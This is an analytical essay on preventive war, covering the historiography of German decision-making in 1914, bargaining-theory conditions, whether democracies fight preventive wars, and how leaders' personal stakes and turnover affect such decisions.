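Fischer's *Griff nach der Weltmacht* (1961) rejected the view, common in West Germany until then, that the powers had slid into war together. He argued that Germany's leaders accepted or wanted a European war because it offered dominance over the continent and a basis for world power. His most striking evidence was the September Programme, a list of war aims that Riezler drafted in September 1914. It called for a weakened France, a dependent Belgium and a central European economic union under German leadership. One objection is that a government may think of such aims only after the fighting has begun. Fischer replied that bankers, industrialists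 and officials had discussed similar ideas before 1914. Those discussions show that people were already considering such aims, but not that Bethmann chose war to achieve them.

Dale Copeland, in *The Origins of Major War* (2000), treats this fear as the main cause of the war. In his theory, the states that start major wars are militarily dominant powers that expect a deep and irreversible decline. Germany had the best army in Europe in 1914, but Russia had about 170 million people to Germany's 67 million and was industrializing. Copeland thinks that German leaders wanted a major war, and that Bethmann spent the crisis arranging for Russia to look like the aggressor so that German socialists would fight and Britain might stay out. This fits well with Müller's diary entry of 1 August, in which he wrote with satisfaction that the government had made Germany appear to be the victim of attack.

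Copeland's account is weakest on the night of 29 July. He has to treat Bethmann's telegrams to Vienna as insincere, whereas most historians think Grey's warning had really frightened Bethmann. Moran takes a position in between. He calls it absurd to say that Germany planned the World War, but argues that Germany wanted a local confrontation that would break the alliance between France and Russia, and accepted the risk of a continental war to get it.

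In a 1990 article, Levy gave the most useful account of the disagreement by asking how each government ranked the possible outcomes. In Levy's view, Germany most wanted a war confined to Austria-Hungary and Serbia, followed by a continental war against Russia and France, then a negotiated settlement, and last a world war that included Britain. Fischer and Copeland would put the continental war first. If Levy is right, the preventive motive explains why German leaders risked a wider war but not what they hoped would happen, and the war that followed was the outcome they had ranked lowest.

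Christopher Clark, in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), doubts that searching for a guilty government explains much. He stresses Serbian officers' support for the assassins, France's encouragement of Russia, and Russia's military preparations, which began on 26 July, before any German mobilization. Samuel Williamson, in *The Outbreak of the First World War* (2014), describes how the case for sole German responsibility has eroded. He notes that many American historians also blamed Germany once the United States had entered the war. Clark's evidence weakens the claim that Germany alone caused the war, but not the claim that Germany feared Russian power, because Jagow and Moltke had described a Russia that would begin preparing for war early and have firm French support.

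#### Everyone's favourable year

Jack Snyder raises a different problem in *Better Now Than Later* (2014), which is that all the great powers of continental Europe, not just Germany, regarded 1914 as a favourable moment for war. In a two-sided contest, one side's chances can fall only if the other's rise, so if Germany was right that it would do worse in 1917, Russia and France should have wanted to wait. Snyder concludes that this paradox exposes the limits of bargaining theory.

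Jack Snyder's explanation is that alliance worries and domestic politics shaped each government's calculations, according to *Jack Snyder in International Security on the Origins of World War I*, a notice from his institute, SIWPS. French leaders, for instance, could be surer of Russian help in a war that began in the Balkans than in one that began over a French interest. A state can therefore prefer an early war because its allies are reliable now, even if its own army will be stronger later. An essay on Good Authority, a political science site, adds that all the continental powers wrongly believed attack was the best defence, and that their offensive preparations frightened one another.

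Levy asks in the title of his reply to Snyder (2015) whether 1914 was really everyone's favourite year for war. Russia is the doubtful case. When its ministers met on 24 July, they knew that their rearmament was incomplete. Alexander Krivoshein, the most influential of them, argued for firmness mainly because earlier concessions had only brought new demands. That was a reason not to yield again, but it does not imply that he thought 1914 was a better time to fight than 1917. If Russia did not prefer to fight in 1914, much of the conflict with bargaining theory disappears, though the theory still has trouble explaining France.

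### How well the case fits the formal conditions

Preventive war made sense for Germany only if the coming shift in power was fast and large compared with the losses that peace would avoid. No German document puts odds on victory, so the numbers here are only an illustration. Suppose that Germany had a 60 per cent chance of winning in 1914 and would have 40 per cent from 1917, that each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of everything at stake by fighting, and that each year counted 95 per cent as much as the one before. War in 1914 is then worth 50 out of 100 to Germany. If Germany keeps half the benefit for three years and Russia then dictates terms, peace is worth only 33. If Germany can bargain well after 1917, peace is worth 50, the same as war. The decision would therefore depend on how Germany expected a strong Russia to behave.

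The cost of war matters just as much. In this example, if war costs Germany more than about half of what is at stake, even the harshest peace is better. In the memorandum of 29 July, Moltke wrote that war would ruin the civilization of almost all of Europe for decades. A rational leader who believed that could choose war only if he also believed that decline would be a catastrophe. Moltke's talk of national survival suggests that he did. But Russia had no plan to attack Germany, as Waldersee had noted and as Moran says Berlin could plainly see. Moran thinks Germany was really trying to keep its military freedom of action, because after 1917 it would have had to adopt a defensive strategy. That change would have been unwelcome, but it would hardly have threatened the survival of the German people.

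The German General Staff's war plan also made the shift in power larger than it needed to be. The plan required victory over France in six weeks, so faster Russian deployment by rail became a mortal danger. An army defending in the west would have lost much less from this, and the fighting of 1914 to 1918 showed how strong the defence was. In 1913 the General Staff stopped updating its alternative plan, which sent the main force east. Its forecast of disaster in 1917 was reasonable given its commitment to a single plan.

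Germany could also have offset some of Russia's growth by calling up more of its young men. It conscripted a much smaller share of them than France did, and Moltke wanted to call up the rest. Officials had resisted this before 1914, partly because of the expense and partly because they did not want more middle-class officers and socialist recruits.

#### A promise nobody asked for

German leaders seem never to have asked Russia to promise limits on the Great Programme or its railways. At the Hague conference of 1899, Russia had proposed a freeze on the size of armies, and Germany had led the opposition.

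Perhaps German leaders thought a Russian promise so plainly worthless that they did not bother to seek one. Russia also had good reasons to refuse a limit on its railways. It needed them for trade and for defence against Austria-Hungary and Japan, and France had made military lines a condition of its funding. But railways are easy to see and slow to build, so Germany would have had years of warning if Russia broke such a limit. That would have made it a much firmer guarantee than a statement of good intentions. In the strongest form of the commitment explanation, the two sides look for a binding deal and find that none is possible. That does not describe 1914, because neither side looked for one.

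The problem of unbelievable promises is much easier to see between Austria-Hungary and Serbia. In 1909 Serbia promised to live on friendly terms with Austria-Hungary, which accused it of breaking that promise in the ultimatum of 1914. This time Austria-Hungary demanded that its own officials take part in the investigation inside Serbia. Serbia refused this demand but accepted most of the ultimatum. On 28 July the Kaiser, who thought Serbia's written promises worthless by themselves, proposed that Austria-Hungary occupy Belgrade, the Serbian capital, as a pledge until Serbia had carried them out.

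#### Why not 1905 or 1909?

Germany's best chance for a preventive war came in 1905. Japan had just destroyed much of Russia's fleet and beaten its army, revolution had broken out in Russian cities, and France would have had to fight almost alone. Germany was quarrelling with France over Morocco that year but did not attack.

Germany did not go to war in 1905, when Russia was weak. This counts against the idea that Germany was waiting for an opportunity to dominate Europe, since it was unlikely to get a better one. A defender of Fischer can answer that German ambitions grew later and that the fleet was not ready. Germany's restraint is consistent with bargaining theory, because few people in Berlin in 1905 expected Russia to recover within a decade.

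The evidence from 1909 is more mixed. When Serbia and Russia objected to Austria-Hungary's annexation of Bosnia, Germany told Russia to accept it, and Russia was too weak to refuse. Moltke later wrote to Conrad that they had missed a chance that would not soon return on such good terms. Yet Germany had got what it wanted without a war, as the theory predicts when the stronger side can make demands and the weaker side knows its own weakness. The humiliation also helped to persuade Russia's leaders that they must rearm and not give way a second time, so Germany had contributed to the shift in power that it feared five years later.

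Moltke made almost the same argument in 1912 as in 1914, but in 1912 the government did not act on it. In between, Russia drew up the Great Programme, and in the spring of 1914 a spy in the Russian embassy in London told German officials that Russia and Britain were holding naval talks. These developments could have made civilians readier to accept the generals' forecast. But the assassination of Franz Ferdinand had also given Austria-Hungary a cause for war with Serbia, so nobody can say how much the forecast alone influenced Bethmann's decision.

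#### Austria-Hungary's own fear

The first decision for war came from Vienna. Land gained in the Balkan Wars of 1912 and 1913 had raised Serbia's population from about 2.9 million to 4.4 million. Austria-Hungary ruled millions of South Slavs, and its leaders feared that an enlarged Serbia would draw them away and break up the empire. Conrad had repeatedly urged war against Serbia. The archduke had been one of the main opponents of such a war, and his death removed that obstacle.

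When the joint ministers of Austria-Hungary met on 7 July, they already had Germany's promise of support and discussed how to use it. Several argued that time favored their enemies, and the war minister said it would be better to fight now than later. The Hungarian prime minister, István Tisza, resisted for another week. Conrad was less hopeful than his German colleagues. He recalled that war in 1909 would have been a game with all the cards on the table, that the chances were still good in 1912, and that by 1914 it was a gamble on everything.

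Vienna's preventive motive was thus at least as strong as Berlin's, and it had a different target. Austria-Hungary would not have dared to attack Serbia without German protection against Russia. Germany's leaders feared that if they restrained their ally again, it would decline further or look for other friends. They also feared that it might not fight in a later war that began over a German interest, so if war had to come, they wanted it to begin in the Balkans. Unlike the two states in the models, Germany and Russia were not bargaining alone, and a compromise that satisfied both might not have satisfied Vienna.

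### What a single documented case can establish

The documents show that leaders of a great power forecast a large shift in power against them, predicted when it would come, and used it as a reason for accepting war. Statistical studies cannot establish this. Moltke, Waldersee, Jagow and Bethmann all made the argument, two of them in papers written before the fighting began, even though they did not expect Russia to attack Germany soon.

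The case is almost no evidence of how often such fears lead to war, because historians study July 1914 so closely precisely because a war followed. Moltke had given the same advice in earlier years when there was no war, and nobody took it. The documents also cannot show what would have happened if Russia had cancelled the Great Programme in June 1914. Austria-Hungary would still have wanted to punish Serbia, and Wilhelm would still have wanted to prove that he was not timid. Bethmann might then have advised caution, as he had in the winter of 1912, but that is a guess, and the volumes of Riezler's diary that might have helped to test it no longer exist.

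## Whether democracies fight preventive wars

Schweller (1992), in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War*, argued that authoritarian leaders of declining states had usually preferred preventive war, while no democracy had ever started one. In 1914, for example, the leaders who chose war answered mainly to emperors. The Reichstag voted money for the war three days after Germany had declared it on Russia, and the Austrian parliament had not met since March. If Schweller was right, the models described so far are incomplete, because they treat all declining states alike.

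### Schweller's explanation

Schweller's claim covers great powers facing a strong rising rival, from Sparta's war with Athens to Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union. He attributes it to public opinion. Citizens bear the taxes and deaths of a war, and in a preventive war they must do so before anyone has attacked them. If the war succeeds, the leader cannot show voters the worse war that it avoided. Voters may also think it wrong to kill large numbers of people because of a forecast, and the legislature can refuse to approve the war. The diplomat George Kennan argued that preventive war also needs secrecy and speed, which the American separation of powers makes difficult.

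In Schweller's model, a declining democracy instead accommodates a rising democracy, as Britain did when it gave way to the United States over the Panama Canal and the Alaskan border. Against a rising authoritarian state, it seeks defensive alliances or builds up its own forces.

Two of these mechanisms fit easily into the bargaining model. Voters' dislike of casualties raises the cost of war to B, the declining state, and elections shorten its leader's time horizon. Levy notes that leaders bear the political costs of a war they fight now but can leave the consequences of delay to their successors. In the running example, where each side starts with an even chance of winning, B never fights if it values next year less than three quarters as much as this year, however large the coming shift in power. A leader who uses the usual discount factor of 0.9 and cares only about his own time in office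 will therefore not start a preventive war if his chance of losing office each year is more than about one in six.

But many leaders care about what happens after they leave office. Levy also cites evidence that people take bigger risks to avoid losses than to make gains, which would make preventive war more tempting to a leader who expects decline. Silverstone (2003) points out in *Can Democracies Initiate Preventive War?* that voters' dislike of casualties applies to every war. Only the moral objection is specific to preventive war, so he looked for evidence of it in American debates.

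### France in 1936 and the United States after 1945

When Hitler sent troops into the demilitarized Rhineland in March 1936, France had a caretaker government and an election a few weeks away. It protested but did not fight. British leaders were no more willing to fight. Stanley Baldwin, the prime minister, later told Parliament that if he had campaigned on rearmament a few years earlier, he would certainly have lost.

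Britain and France's failure to attack Germany in the 1930s is one of Schweller's main cases, but democracy is not the only possible explanation for it. The historian Stephen Schuker thinks Germany was already far stronger than France and Britain combined. If so, it was too late for a preventive war. Williamson Murray disagrees and thinks the Allies could have won as late as 1938. Levy and the political scientist Norrin Ripsman found that Britain expected the shift in Germany's favour to be temporary, which gave it a reason to delay. Any government that expected this, elected or not, might have waited.

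The United States after 1945 seems a better test, because it alone had the atomic bomb and it expected the Soviet Union to get one. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, wrote in 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" country would destroy any potential enemy's capacity to make atomic weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued on moral grounds for acting before a nuclear war between two armed powers became possible. Others, such as the former secretary of war Henry Stimson, thought preventive war would betray American values.

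For the first few years, though, the United States could not have carried out such an attack. It had 13 atomic weapons in July 1947. During the Berlin crisis of 1948, the defence secretary and the air force chief recommended that Truman consider a plan requiring about 100 bombs, but the country had 50, and 32 aircraft to carry them. Silverstone concludes that America's moral limits "were never truly put to the test" in this period. He adds that Truman never ordered a crash programme to build the force a preventive war would have needed.

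The moral argument against preventive war was most explicit in 1950, the year after the first Soviet nuclear test. NSC-68, which set out American Cold War strategy, predicted that by 1954 the Soviet Union would have 200 bombs and could deliver at least 100 of them to American targets. It still rejected preventive war, arguing that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant and would doubt that the war was just. Truman told the public that such a war was "the weapon of dictators". Major General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, lost his post after he publicly favoured preventive war.

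Officials sometimes considered preventive war in private while rejecting it in public. In 1954 Eisenhower told reporters that he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed preventive war, but a year earlier he had raised the question himself in his letter to Dulles about the cost of deterrence. The historian Marc Trachtenberg gives this private thinking more weight, and argues in *Preventive War and U.S. Foreign Policy* (2007) that preventive ideas had influenced American policy since the 1940s much more than critics of the Bush administration supposed. On this view, the 2003 invasion of Iraq was a less radical departure than it seemed.

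In *Preventive War and American Democracy*, Silverstone argues that for several decades after the Second World War, Americans regarded going to war without an attack or an imminent threat as plain aggression, but that this norm had lost its force by 2003. In an earlier paper, he reports that 77 per cent of senators and 69 per cent of representatives voted to authorize force against Iraq. Many opponents objected specifically to fighting without an imminent threat, and nearly all of them were liberals. Most supporters accepted that the danger was hard to prove, but the link they drew between Iraq and future terrorism persuaded them.

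The two accounts are compatible, since officials can spend decades discussing a policy that the public would not accept. But the Iraq war is weak evidence that the norm against preventive war faded, because Iraq was a far less dangerous opponent than the Soviet Union. The United States might have attacked such a state in 1950 too. Testing whether the norm weakened would require a case after 2001 in which American leaders considered preventive war against a strong state.

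### Israel in 1956

In September 1955 Egypt announced that it would buy a large quantity of Soviet-designed tanks and aircraft from Czechoslovakia. Israel's leaders believed a second war with the Arab states was inevitable, and at first they could not get comparable weapons from France or the United States. David Ben-Gurion, who became prime minister again that autumn, proposed seizing the Straits of Tiran, but most of his cabinet refused. Schweller's theory describes the cabinet's first decision well.

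Less than a year later, Israel attacked. By then Moshe Sharett, the main advocate of caution, had left the government, France was supplying tanks and jets, and Egypt had nationalized the Suez Canal. Israel, Britain and France secretly agreed on a joint war in October. The full Israeli cabinet approved it only on 28 October, and Golani (2010), in *The Sinai War and Suez Crisis, 1956-7*, dates the invasion to the next day. British and French aircraft joined in on 31 October. The three democracies acted with the secrecy and speed that Kennan thought so difficult, though he was writing about the American system.

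*Democracy and Preventive War* (Levy and Gochal 2001) examines Israel's 1956 Sinai Campaign as a challenge to Schweller's argument. Levy later cited the campaign as a war for which a preventive motive may have been necessary but was not sufficient, so calling it a "preventive war" would be misleading. Even so, he considers the claim that democracies never fight preventive wars too strong. He finds it plausible that they are less likely than other states to fight them, and thinks researchers should test this.

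Historians disagree about how much the Czech arms mattered. Mordechai Bar-On, an Israeli officer who became a historian of the war, argued that Israel fought to address the consequences of the arms deal, according to a review in Middle East Quarterly. Guy Laron, in *Logic dictates that they may attack when they feel they can win* (2009), used Czechoslovak and Soviet reports to show that the Egyptian army was struggling to absorb the weapons. Israeli intelligence analysts still thought it no match for their own army. This is strong evidence against the idea that Israel feared an imminent attack, but weaker evidence against a preventive motive, because Egypt might have learned to use the weapons in a few years.

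Israel also had other reasons to fight. Laron argues in *The domestic sources of Israel's decision to launch the 1956 Sinai campaign* (2015) that domestic factors mattered as much as external ones. Mass immigration had caused a severe economic crisis, and Ben-Gurion, the party bosses and the army each saw war as a way to advance their own aims. If that is right, democratic politics helped to cause the war, the opposite of what Schweller's mechanisms predict. Quillette's *Reshaping the Middle East* (2026) describes the war as an attempt to rearrange the region. Ben-Gurion did propose dividing Jordan and changing Lebanon's borders at the secret talks, but his partners did not take this up.

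### How definitions decide the answer

Schweller limits his claim in ways that exclude most of the apparent counterexamples. He counts only conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths, leaves out imperial wars, and argues that public opinion restrains democracies from attacking strong opponents but not weak ones.

| Case | Was the target strong? | Was it a war by Schweller's count? | Was prevention the main motive? |
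|---|---|---|---|
| Israel against Egypt, 1956 | Larger than Israel, but weaker in Israeli estimates | Yes | Disputed |
| Israel against Iraq's reactor, 1981 | Roughly Israel's equal on paper | No | Yes |
| Israel against Syria's reactor, 2007 | No | No | Yes |
| United States against Iraq, 2003 | No | Yes | Disputed |

None of these cases clearly contradicts Schweller, because each fails, or arguably fails, at least one of his tests. But if "preventive war" includes any use of force to stop a rival from becoming stronger, democracies have fought preventive wars repeatedly, including in June 2025. Silverstone called Israel's 1981 raid a preventive strike but also wrote that invading Iraq would make the United States the first democracy to fight a preventive war, which is consistent only if a strike does not count as a war.

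Schweller's limits make sense for his question, which was what great powers do when a rival is about to overtake them, but they leave very few cases. Britain faced the United States and then Germany, France faced Germany, and the United States faced the Soviet Union. If there were five such cases, and declining states attacked one time in three whether or not they were democracies, the chance of seeing no attacks would still be about 13 per cent. A record without exceptions is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, particularly when other explanations fit several of the cases.

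### What voters say about preventive strikes

Survey experiments avoid the shortage of cases by describing a hypothetical crisis and randomly varying its details. Tomz and Weeks (2013), in *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, surveyed 762 British and 1,273 American adults. Respondents read about a country with unclear motives that would have its first nuclear bomb within six months. The experiment varied whether the country was a democracy, along with other details such as whether it was an ally. Respondents then said whether they would support a strike on the country's nuclear sites.

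| | Support for striking a non-democracy | Support for striking a democracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 34% | 21% | 13 points |
| United States | 53% | 42% | 11 points |

Respondents saw a nuclear-armed democracy as less threatening and an attack on one as more immoral. Their beliefs about a strike's cost and chance of success made little difference.

The survey was designed to measure how much a target's regime matters, but the overall levels of support are more relevant to Schweller's argument. A majority of Americans would support bombing a non-democracy that had attacked nobody, which is hard to reconcile with an American aversion to preventive war. In a real crisis, support could be lower because the public would also hear from opponents and might worry about retaliation, or higher if a president argued for the strike.

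Researchers have repeated the experiment in many countries and usually found the same reluctance to attack democracies. Some now argue that race partly explains this reluctance, because respondents may picture a democracy as a country of people like themselves. In Brazil and China, however, approval by the United Nations affected support for force more than the target's type of regime did. Once researchers took UN approval into account, Chinese respondents did not seem to distinguish between democracies and other states.

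Some Americans would accept enormous harm to foreigners. The political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked about a war that Iran had started, so their scenario was not preventive. Respondents could choose a ground invasion that would kill 20,000 American troops or a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and more than half preferred the strike. With a third option, a deal that let Iran's supreme leader keep a spiritual role without political power, 41.1 per cent chose the deal and 40.3 per cent still preferred the strike, as War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* reports. These answers make it less certain that the nuclear strategist Bernard Brodie was right in 1959 to doubt that Americans could acquiesce in a preventive slaughter and go back to normal life.

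Voters probably influence democracies' decisions to use force, but they can push a government towards a strike as well as away from one. Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2019), in *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*, gave members of the Israeli parliament a hypothetical crisis and varied what they were told about public opinion. The members were more willing to use force when told the public favoured it, and thought that defying the public would be politically damaging.

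### Whether a rising democracy's promise is easier to believe

Schweller asks what a declining democracy will do, and Levy notes that most case studies neglect the rising state. But the commitment problem is about whether the declining state can believe the rising state's promises, so a rising democracy might avert war if its institutions made its promises more believable.

One reason to trust a democracy is that its citizens would gain little from conquest. In *A Simple Political Economy of Relations among Democracies and Autocracies* (2013), Fearon argues that taking territory does not normally lower a citizen's taxes or improve public services, whereas a king gains new subjects to tax, so democracies are less likely to fight wars of conquest. But a declining state may fear a rising state's influence rather than conquest, as in Fearon's example of Iraq and the price of oil, and a democracy's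 citizens can benefit from cheap oil too.

Public opinion may also restrain a rising democracy only as long as its rival seems harmless. In *Domestic Political Survival and International Conflict*, Baliga, Lucca and Sjöström model a leader who loses the median voter's support by attacking a country that is not hostile, but who also risks losing power by failing to stand up to a threat. In their data for 1816 to 2000, limited democracies, in which leaders answer to only some of the public, were the most aggressive type of state. Democracies' aggression also rose faster than other states' as their surroundings grew more hostile. A rival that arms out of fear of a rising democracy could therefore weaken the public's restraint on that democracy.

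Open debate also helps avoid preventive war, because budgets, hearings and newspapers make a large arms programme hard to hide. In Debs and Monteiro's model, a rival that can see whether a state is arming has no reason to attack on suspicion. But democracies can still hide large programmes. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, and Truman learned the details only when he became president. Stalin knew about the project mainly because he had spies in it.

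Legal limits have a mixed record. When the United States went to war with Spain in 1898, Congress passed a resolution promising not to annex Cuba. The United States kept that promise, but before withdrawing its troops it made Cuba accept an American right to intervene. Courts are also unlikely to protect a foreign rival. In December 1978, senators sued President Carter for deciding to end the defence treaty with Taiwan without the Senate's consent. A year later the Supreme Court dismissed the case without settling whether he had that power.

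#### When governments change

Elections also make promises less reliable, because the next government may not share the views of the one that made them. The United States agreed to limits on Iran's nuclear programme in 2015 under President Obama and left the agreement in 2018 under President Trump. In 2002 it withdrew from a 1972 treaty with the Soviet Union that limited missile defences.

In the running example, A's chance of winning a war will rise from 50 to 80 per cent. Suppose A sincerely promises to keep giving B half of the benefit every year, but each year there is some chance that a new government will break the promise for good and leave B with a tenth. War now is worth 4 to B, so B will wait only if that yearly chance is below about 3.7 per cent, or about one in seven over a four-year term. If A promised B 60 per cent instead of half, B could tolerate more political uncertainty,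 up to a yearly chance of 7.4 per cent.

An authoritarian state does not necessarily do better on this test. Its leader may stay for decades, but he can change his mind without an election. Hitler promised at Munich in September 1938 that he had no further territorial demands in Europe, and occupied Prague less than six months later. A democracy's rival gets some warning, because it knows when the next election is and can hear what the candidates say. But the warning is useful only if the rival can still respond to a broken promise after the balance of power has shifted.

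### A democracy and an authoritarian state with nuclear weapons

The Cold War is the longest case of a democracy and an authoritarian state facing each other with nuclear weapons, and each side at some point expected to decline. The United States lost its nuclear advantage in the 1950s. In the 1980s the Soviet Union fell behind economically and technologically, and by 1991 it had lost its allies in Eastern Europe and broken up. Schweller's theory predicts American restraint but gives no reason to expect the same from Soviet leaders, who did not have to face voters, though Schweller allows that authoritarian states in decline do not always attack. The simplest explanation for both sides' restraint is that a war would have been catastrophic. If that explanation is right, regime type made little difference.

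The Soviet case matters more for a race to build AGI in which the United States leads China. The declining state would be China, which is authoritarian, so democratic aversion to preventive war would not restrain it. Any reassurance would have to come from the character of the leading state. Chinese leaders would have to believe that American voters, legislators and judges would stop a future president from exploiting a decisive advantage over China. Nothing in the American record since 1945 tests that belief directly. The closest case is the American nuclear monopoly, when Truman did not use the bomb against the Soviet Union. Stalin did not rely on that restraint and built his own bomb as fast as he could.

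## How leaders' personal stakes and beliefs affect the decision

Even in the same kind of state, leaders who face the same shift in power may stand to gain or lose different things from a war and hold different beliefs about the rival. Comparing democracies with autocracies misses these differences.

### A leader who pays less than the country

Suppose that A's chance of winning a war against B will rise from 50 to 60 per cent next year, and that next year counts 90 per cent as much as this one. Fearon's condition, $d\,p_2 - p_1 > c(1-d)^2$, becomes $0.04 > 0.01c$, so B fights only if war costs it less than 4. A country that would lose 5 stays at peace. But if its leader feels only a fifth of that loss, because other families do the fighting and taxpayers fund the war, his own cost is 1 and he chooses war.

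| Share of the cost B's leader feels | War now, to the leader | Best peace A could offer | Result | What the country ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 1 | Peace | 0 |
| Four fifths | 1 | 1 | Peace, just | 1 |
| One fifth | 4 | 3.70 | War | 0 |

The last column uses the full cost of 5 and assumes, as before, that A offers no more than it has to. A leader who feels the full cost would rather submit than fight, so A takes everything. A slightly callous leader does better for his country, because A has to give up all of the first year's benefit to keep him at peace.

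Jackson and Morelli's *Political Bias and War* defines a leader's political bias as his share of the gains from war divided by his share of the costs. The leader in the bottom row has a bias of 5 if he receives his full share of the gains. Those gains could include conquered wealth, personal glory or a better chance of re-election. A leader who expects a lost war to end his career may have a bias below 1, in which case he will avoid some wars that would benefit the country.

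In one example, two countries are equally rich and equally likely to win. War destroys a tenth of each side's wealth, and the winner takes 40 per cent of the loser's. Without payments between them, a country attacks only if its leader's bias is above 1.5. If one leader has a bias of 3 and the other is unbiased (a bias of 1), the unbiased leader avoids war by paying a tenth of his country's wealth. If both have a bias of 3, no payment can prevent war.

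Two unbiased leaders never fight in this model as long as they can pay each other and the side that receives a payment keeps the peace. Without that guarantee even unbiased leaders may fight, so bias doesn't replace the commitment problem as an explanation for war. A larger payment can also fail to prevent a war that a smaller one would prevent. In another example, a payment of 10 would raise the aggressor's chance of winning to 75 per cent and the aggressor would still attack, while a payment of 8 would leave the odds nearly even and prevent the war.

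Jackson and Morelli also find that at least one of the two countries will want a biased leader, for the reason the table illustrates. Krainin and Slinkman (2017), in *Bargaining with a biased autocrat*, extend the model to a leader who stays in power for a long time. A country that can choose its leader then always picks one biased towards war, and war sometimes comes only after a substantial delay. When power is uneven, a country may knowingly pick an aggressive leader who eventually takes it into a war. They suggest that badly disadvantaged rebel groups might do the same. These results describe what citizens would gain, and they don't show that citizens choose leaders this way.

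There is some direct evidence that personal stakes matter. *No Kin In The Game* finds that members of the US Congress with draft-age sons were less likely to vote for conscription than members with draft-age daughters. The comparison is persuasive because a child's sex is close to random, though voting for a draft is quite different from starting a war.

Leaders can also gain power at home through war. Benmelech and Monteiro (2026), in *War and Democratic Backsliding*, find that executives use wars to censor the press, purge judges and suspend constitutions, and that none of this makes victory more likely. But they find these effects in civil wars, not in wars between states, so we can infer little from their evidence about preventive war against a foreign rival.

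### Fear of losing office

Suppose a leader has a 20 per cent chance of keeping office if he accepts his country's decline. If he fights, he has a 50 per cent chance of winning the war and keeping office, and he loses office if defeated. War therefore improves his chance of keeping office, and political scientists call his choice to fight gambling for resurrection. The same war would reduce that chance for a leader who has a 90 per cent chance of keeping office in peacetime.

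This can be consistent with the earlier point that a leader with a short time horizon has little reason to fight a preventive war. An insecure leader cares less about his country's loss of power ten years away and more about anything that might keep him in office this year. If he goes to war, the coming shift in power may have little to do with his decision, although he can cite it in public as a respectable reason.

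Croco and Weeks, in *War outcomes and leader tenure*, argue that a lost war endangers a leader more when people hold him responsible for entering it and when the country's institutions make him easy to remove, so the danger doesn't depend on regime type alone. A leader who starts a preventive war is plainly responsible for it, since his country had not been attacked, while a successor who inherits the war is safer. On this argument, a preventive war should be especially risky for a leader who is easy to remove.

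Menachem Begin and Anthony Eden both gambled on force, with different political results. Begin, the Israeli prime minister, ordered the raid on Iraq's reactor three weeks before the election of June 1981, and his party finished only about 10,000 votes ahead of its main rival. Eden, the British prime minister, resigned within months of the Suez operation of 1956. Begin reportedly feared that his opponent, Shimon Peres, would never order the raid if he won, so electoral gain may not have been Begin's only motive. An incumbent who expects a more cautious successor has a reason to strike before leaving office, even if the strike loses him votes.

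### Promises from a leader who may be replaced

A new leader may break a predecessor's promises and may also change the balance of power. Replacing a poor war leader with a good one would strengthen A just as a new weapon would. Suppose the successor would permanently raise A's chance of winning from 50 to 80 per cent. B then attacks if it thinks the chance of the successor taking over by next year is more than about 22 per cent, the same threshold as for the weapon in Bas and Coe's model. B may attack even if it trusts A's present leader. A rival could have the same worry about future governments of a state that led in AGI.

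Turnover can instead favour peace if the rival's present leader is the problem. Schub's *When Prospective Leader Turnover Promotes Peace* starts from Powell's case in which deterring a rival forever costs more than fighting it once. Such a state may still wait if the rival's next leader could be easier to live with. In the earlier example, two states spend 8 per cent of their resources on arms each year, and a war would permanently destroy 5 per cent. If a new leader would let them cut arms spending to 2 per cent, and $d = 0.9$, the two together are better off waiting when the chance of getting such a leader is above about 11 per cent a year.

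Schub's data on rival states fit this argument. According to PRI (2021), when peace was costly, having two changes of leader in ten years was associated with a yearly chance of war about two percentage points lower. That is a considerable difference, because wars are rare in any given year. However, past turnover is only a rough guide to the turnover a rival expected, and countries that change leaders often may differ in other ways.

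*Same as the Old Boss?* argues that new leaders have a reason to bluff about their resolve early on, to build a reputation, and that both they and their foreign rivals then take steps that raise the risk of war. This requires real uncertainty about the new leader and an expectation of further dealings with him. Schub writes about the time before a change of leader, while *Same as the Old Boss?* is mostly about the time after it, so both could be right.

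Rivals can also use leadership turnover to enforce agreements. *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation* models a state that refuses to cooperate with any leader who cheats, for as long as he stays in office. The leader's citizens then have a reason to remove him, provided doing so isn't too hard. The threat should work best on countries where voters can easily remove a leader. It would be much weaker against a state that had just gained a large lead, because its citizens would lose less when their rival stopped cooperating.

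*A certain gamble* (2023) argues that only a change in the rival's governing institutions is likely to end a rivalry, because a friendlier leader's conciliatory policy may not last after the leader leaves office.

### Why Kennedy and Johnson differed over China's bomb

China was developing a nuclear weapon while John Kennedy and then Lyndon Johnson were president. Kennedy had officials study how to destroy the programme by force. Johnson took office in November 1963. As China's first test approached the following year, he decided not to attack. *All Options on the Table* (Whitlark, 2021) attributes such differences to beliefs that leaders bring to office.

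Whitlark asked what each leader thought would happen as nuclear weapons spread, and whether he thought a particular country could be deterred once it had them. To avoid inferring beliefs from later decisions, she used material from before each leader took power, including letters, diaries, student theses and military service records. She applied the method to five American presidents and three Israeli prime ministers. Kennedy's Harvard thesis criticized Britain for recognizing the Nazi threat too slowly, and he later doubted that the United States could deter a nuclear-armed China. Bill Clinton called for action against the spread of nuclear weapons in his 1992 campaign, and two years later his administration considered attacking North Korea's programme. His predecessor, George H. W. Bush, had not considered an attack.

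Volpe (2018) reviews Whitlark's earlier article on Kennedy and Johnson in *Article Review 91* and finds her account compelling, but raises several problems. Kennedy had already ordered the studies, so Johnson may have looked at the options and thought it was too late. Johnson also appointed a committee after the Chinese test that did examine the use of force. Senior officials under the elder Bush, such as Dick Cheney, were deeply pessimistic about nuclear proliferation, yet they ruled out force against North Korea to protect their diplomacy.

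Volpe also doubts that optimism about nuclear weapons is common enough among American leaders to explain why preventive attacks are so rare. The historian Francis Gavin believes that the temptation to use force has persisted in American policy regardless of who was president. Trachtenberg's view is closer to Whitlark's: he thinks people are drawn to preventive war only when they judge a particular conflict unmanageable.

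Kennedy and Johnson differed on whether to study an attack, but neither attacked. The same is true of Bush and Clinton over North Korea. These pairs are good evidence that a president's beliefs affect which options he examines, but much weaker evidence that they determine whether a war happens, because the cost of fighting may have deterred all four presidents.

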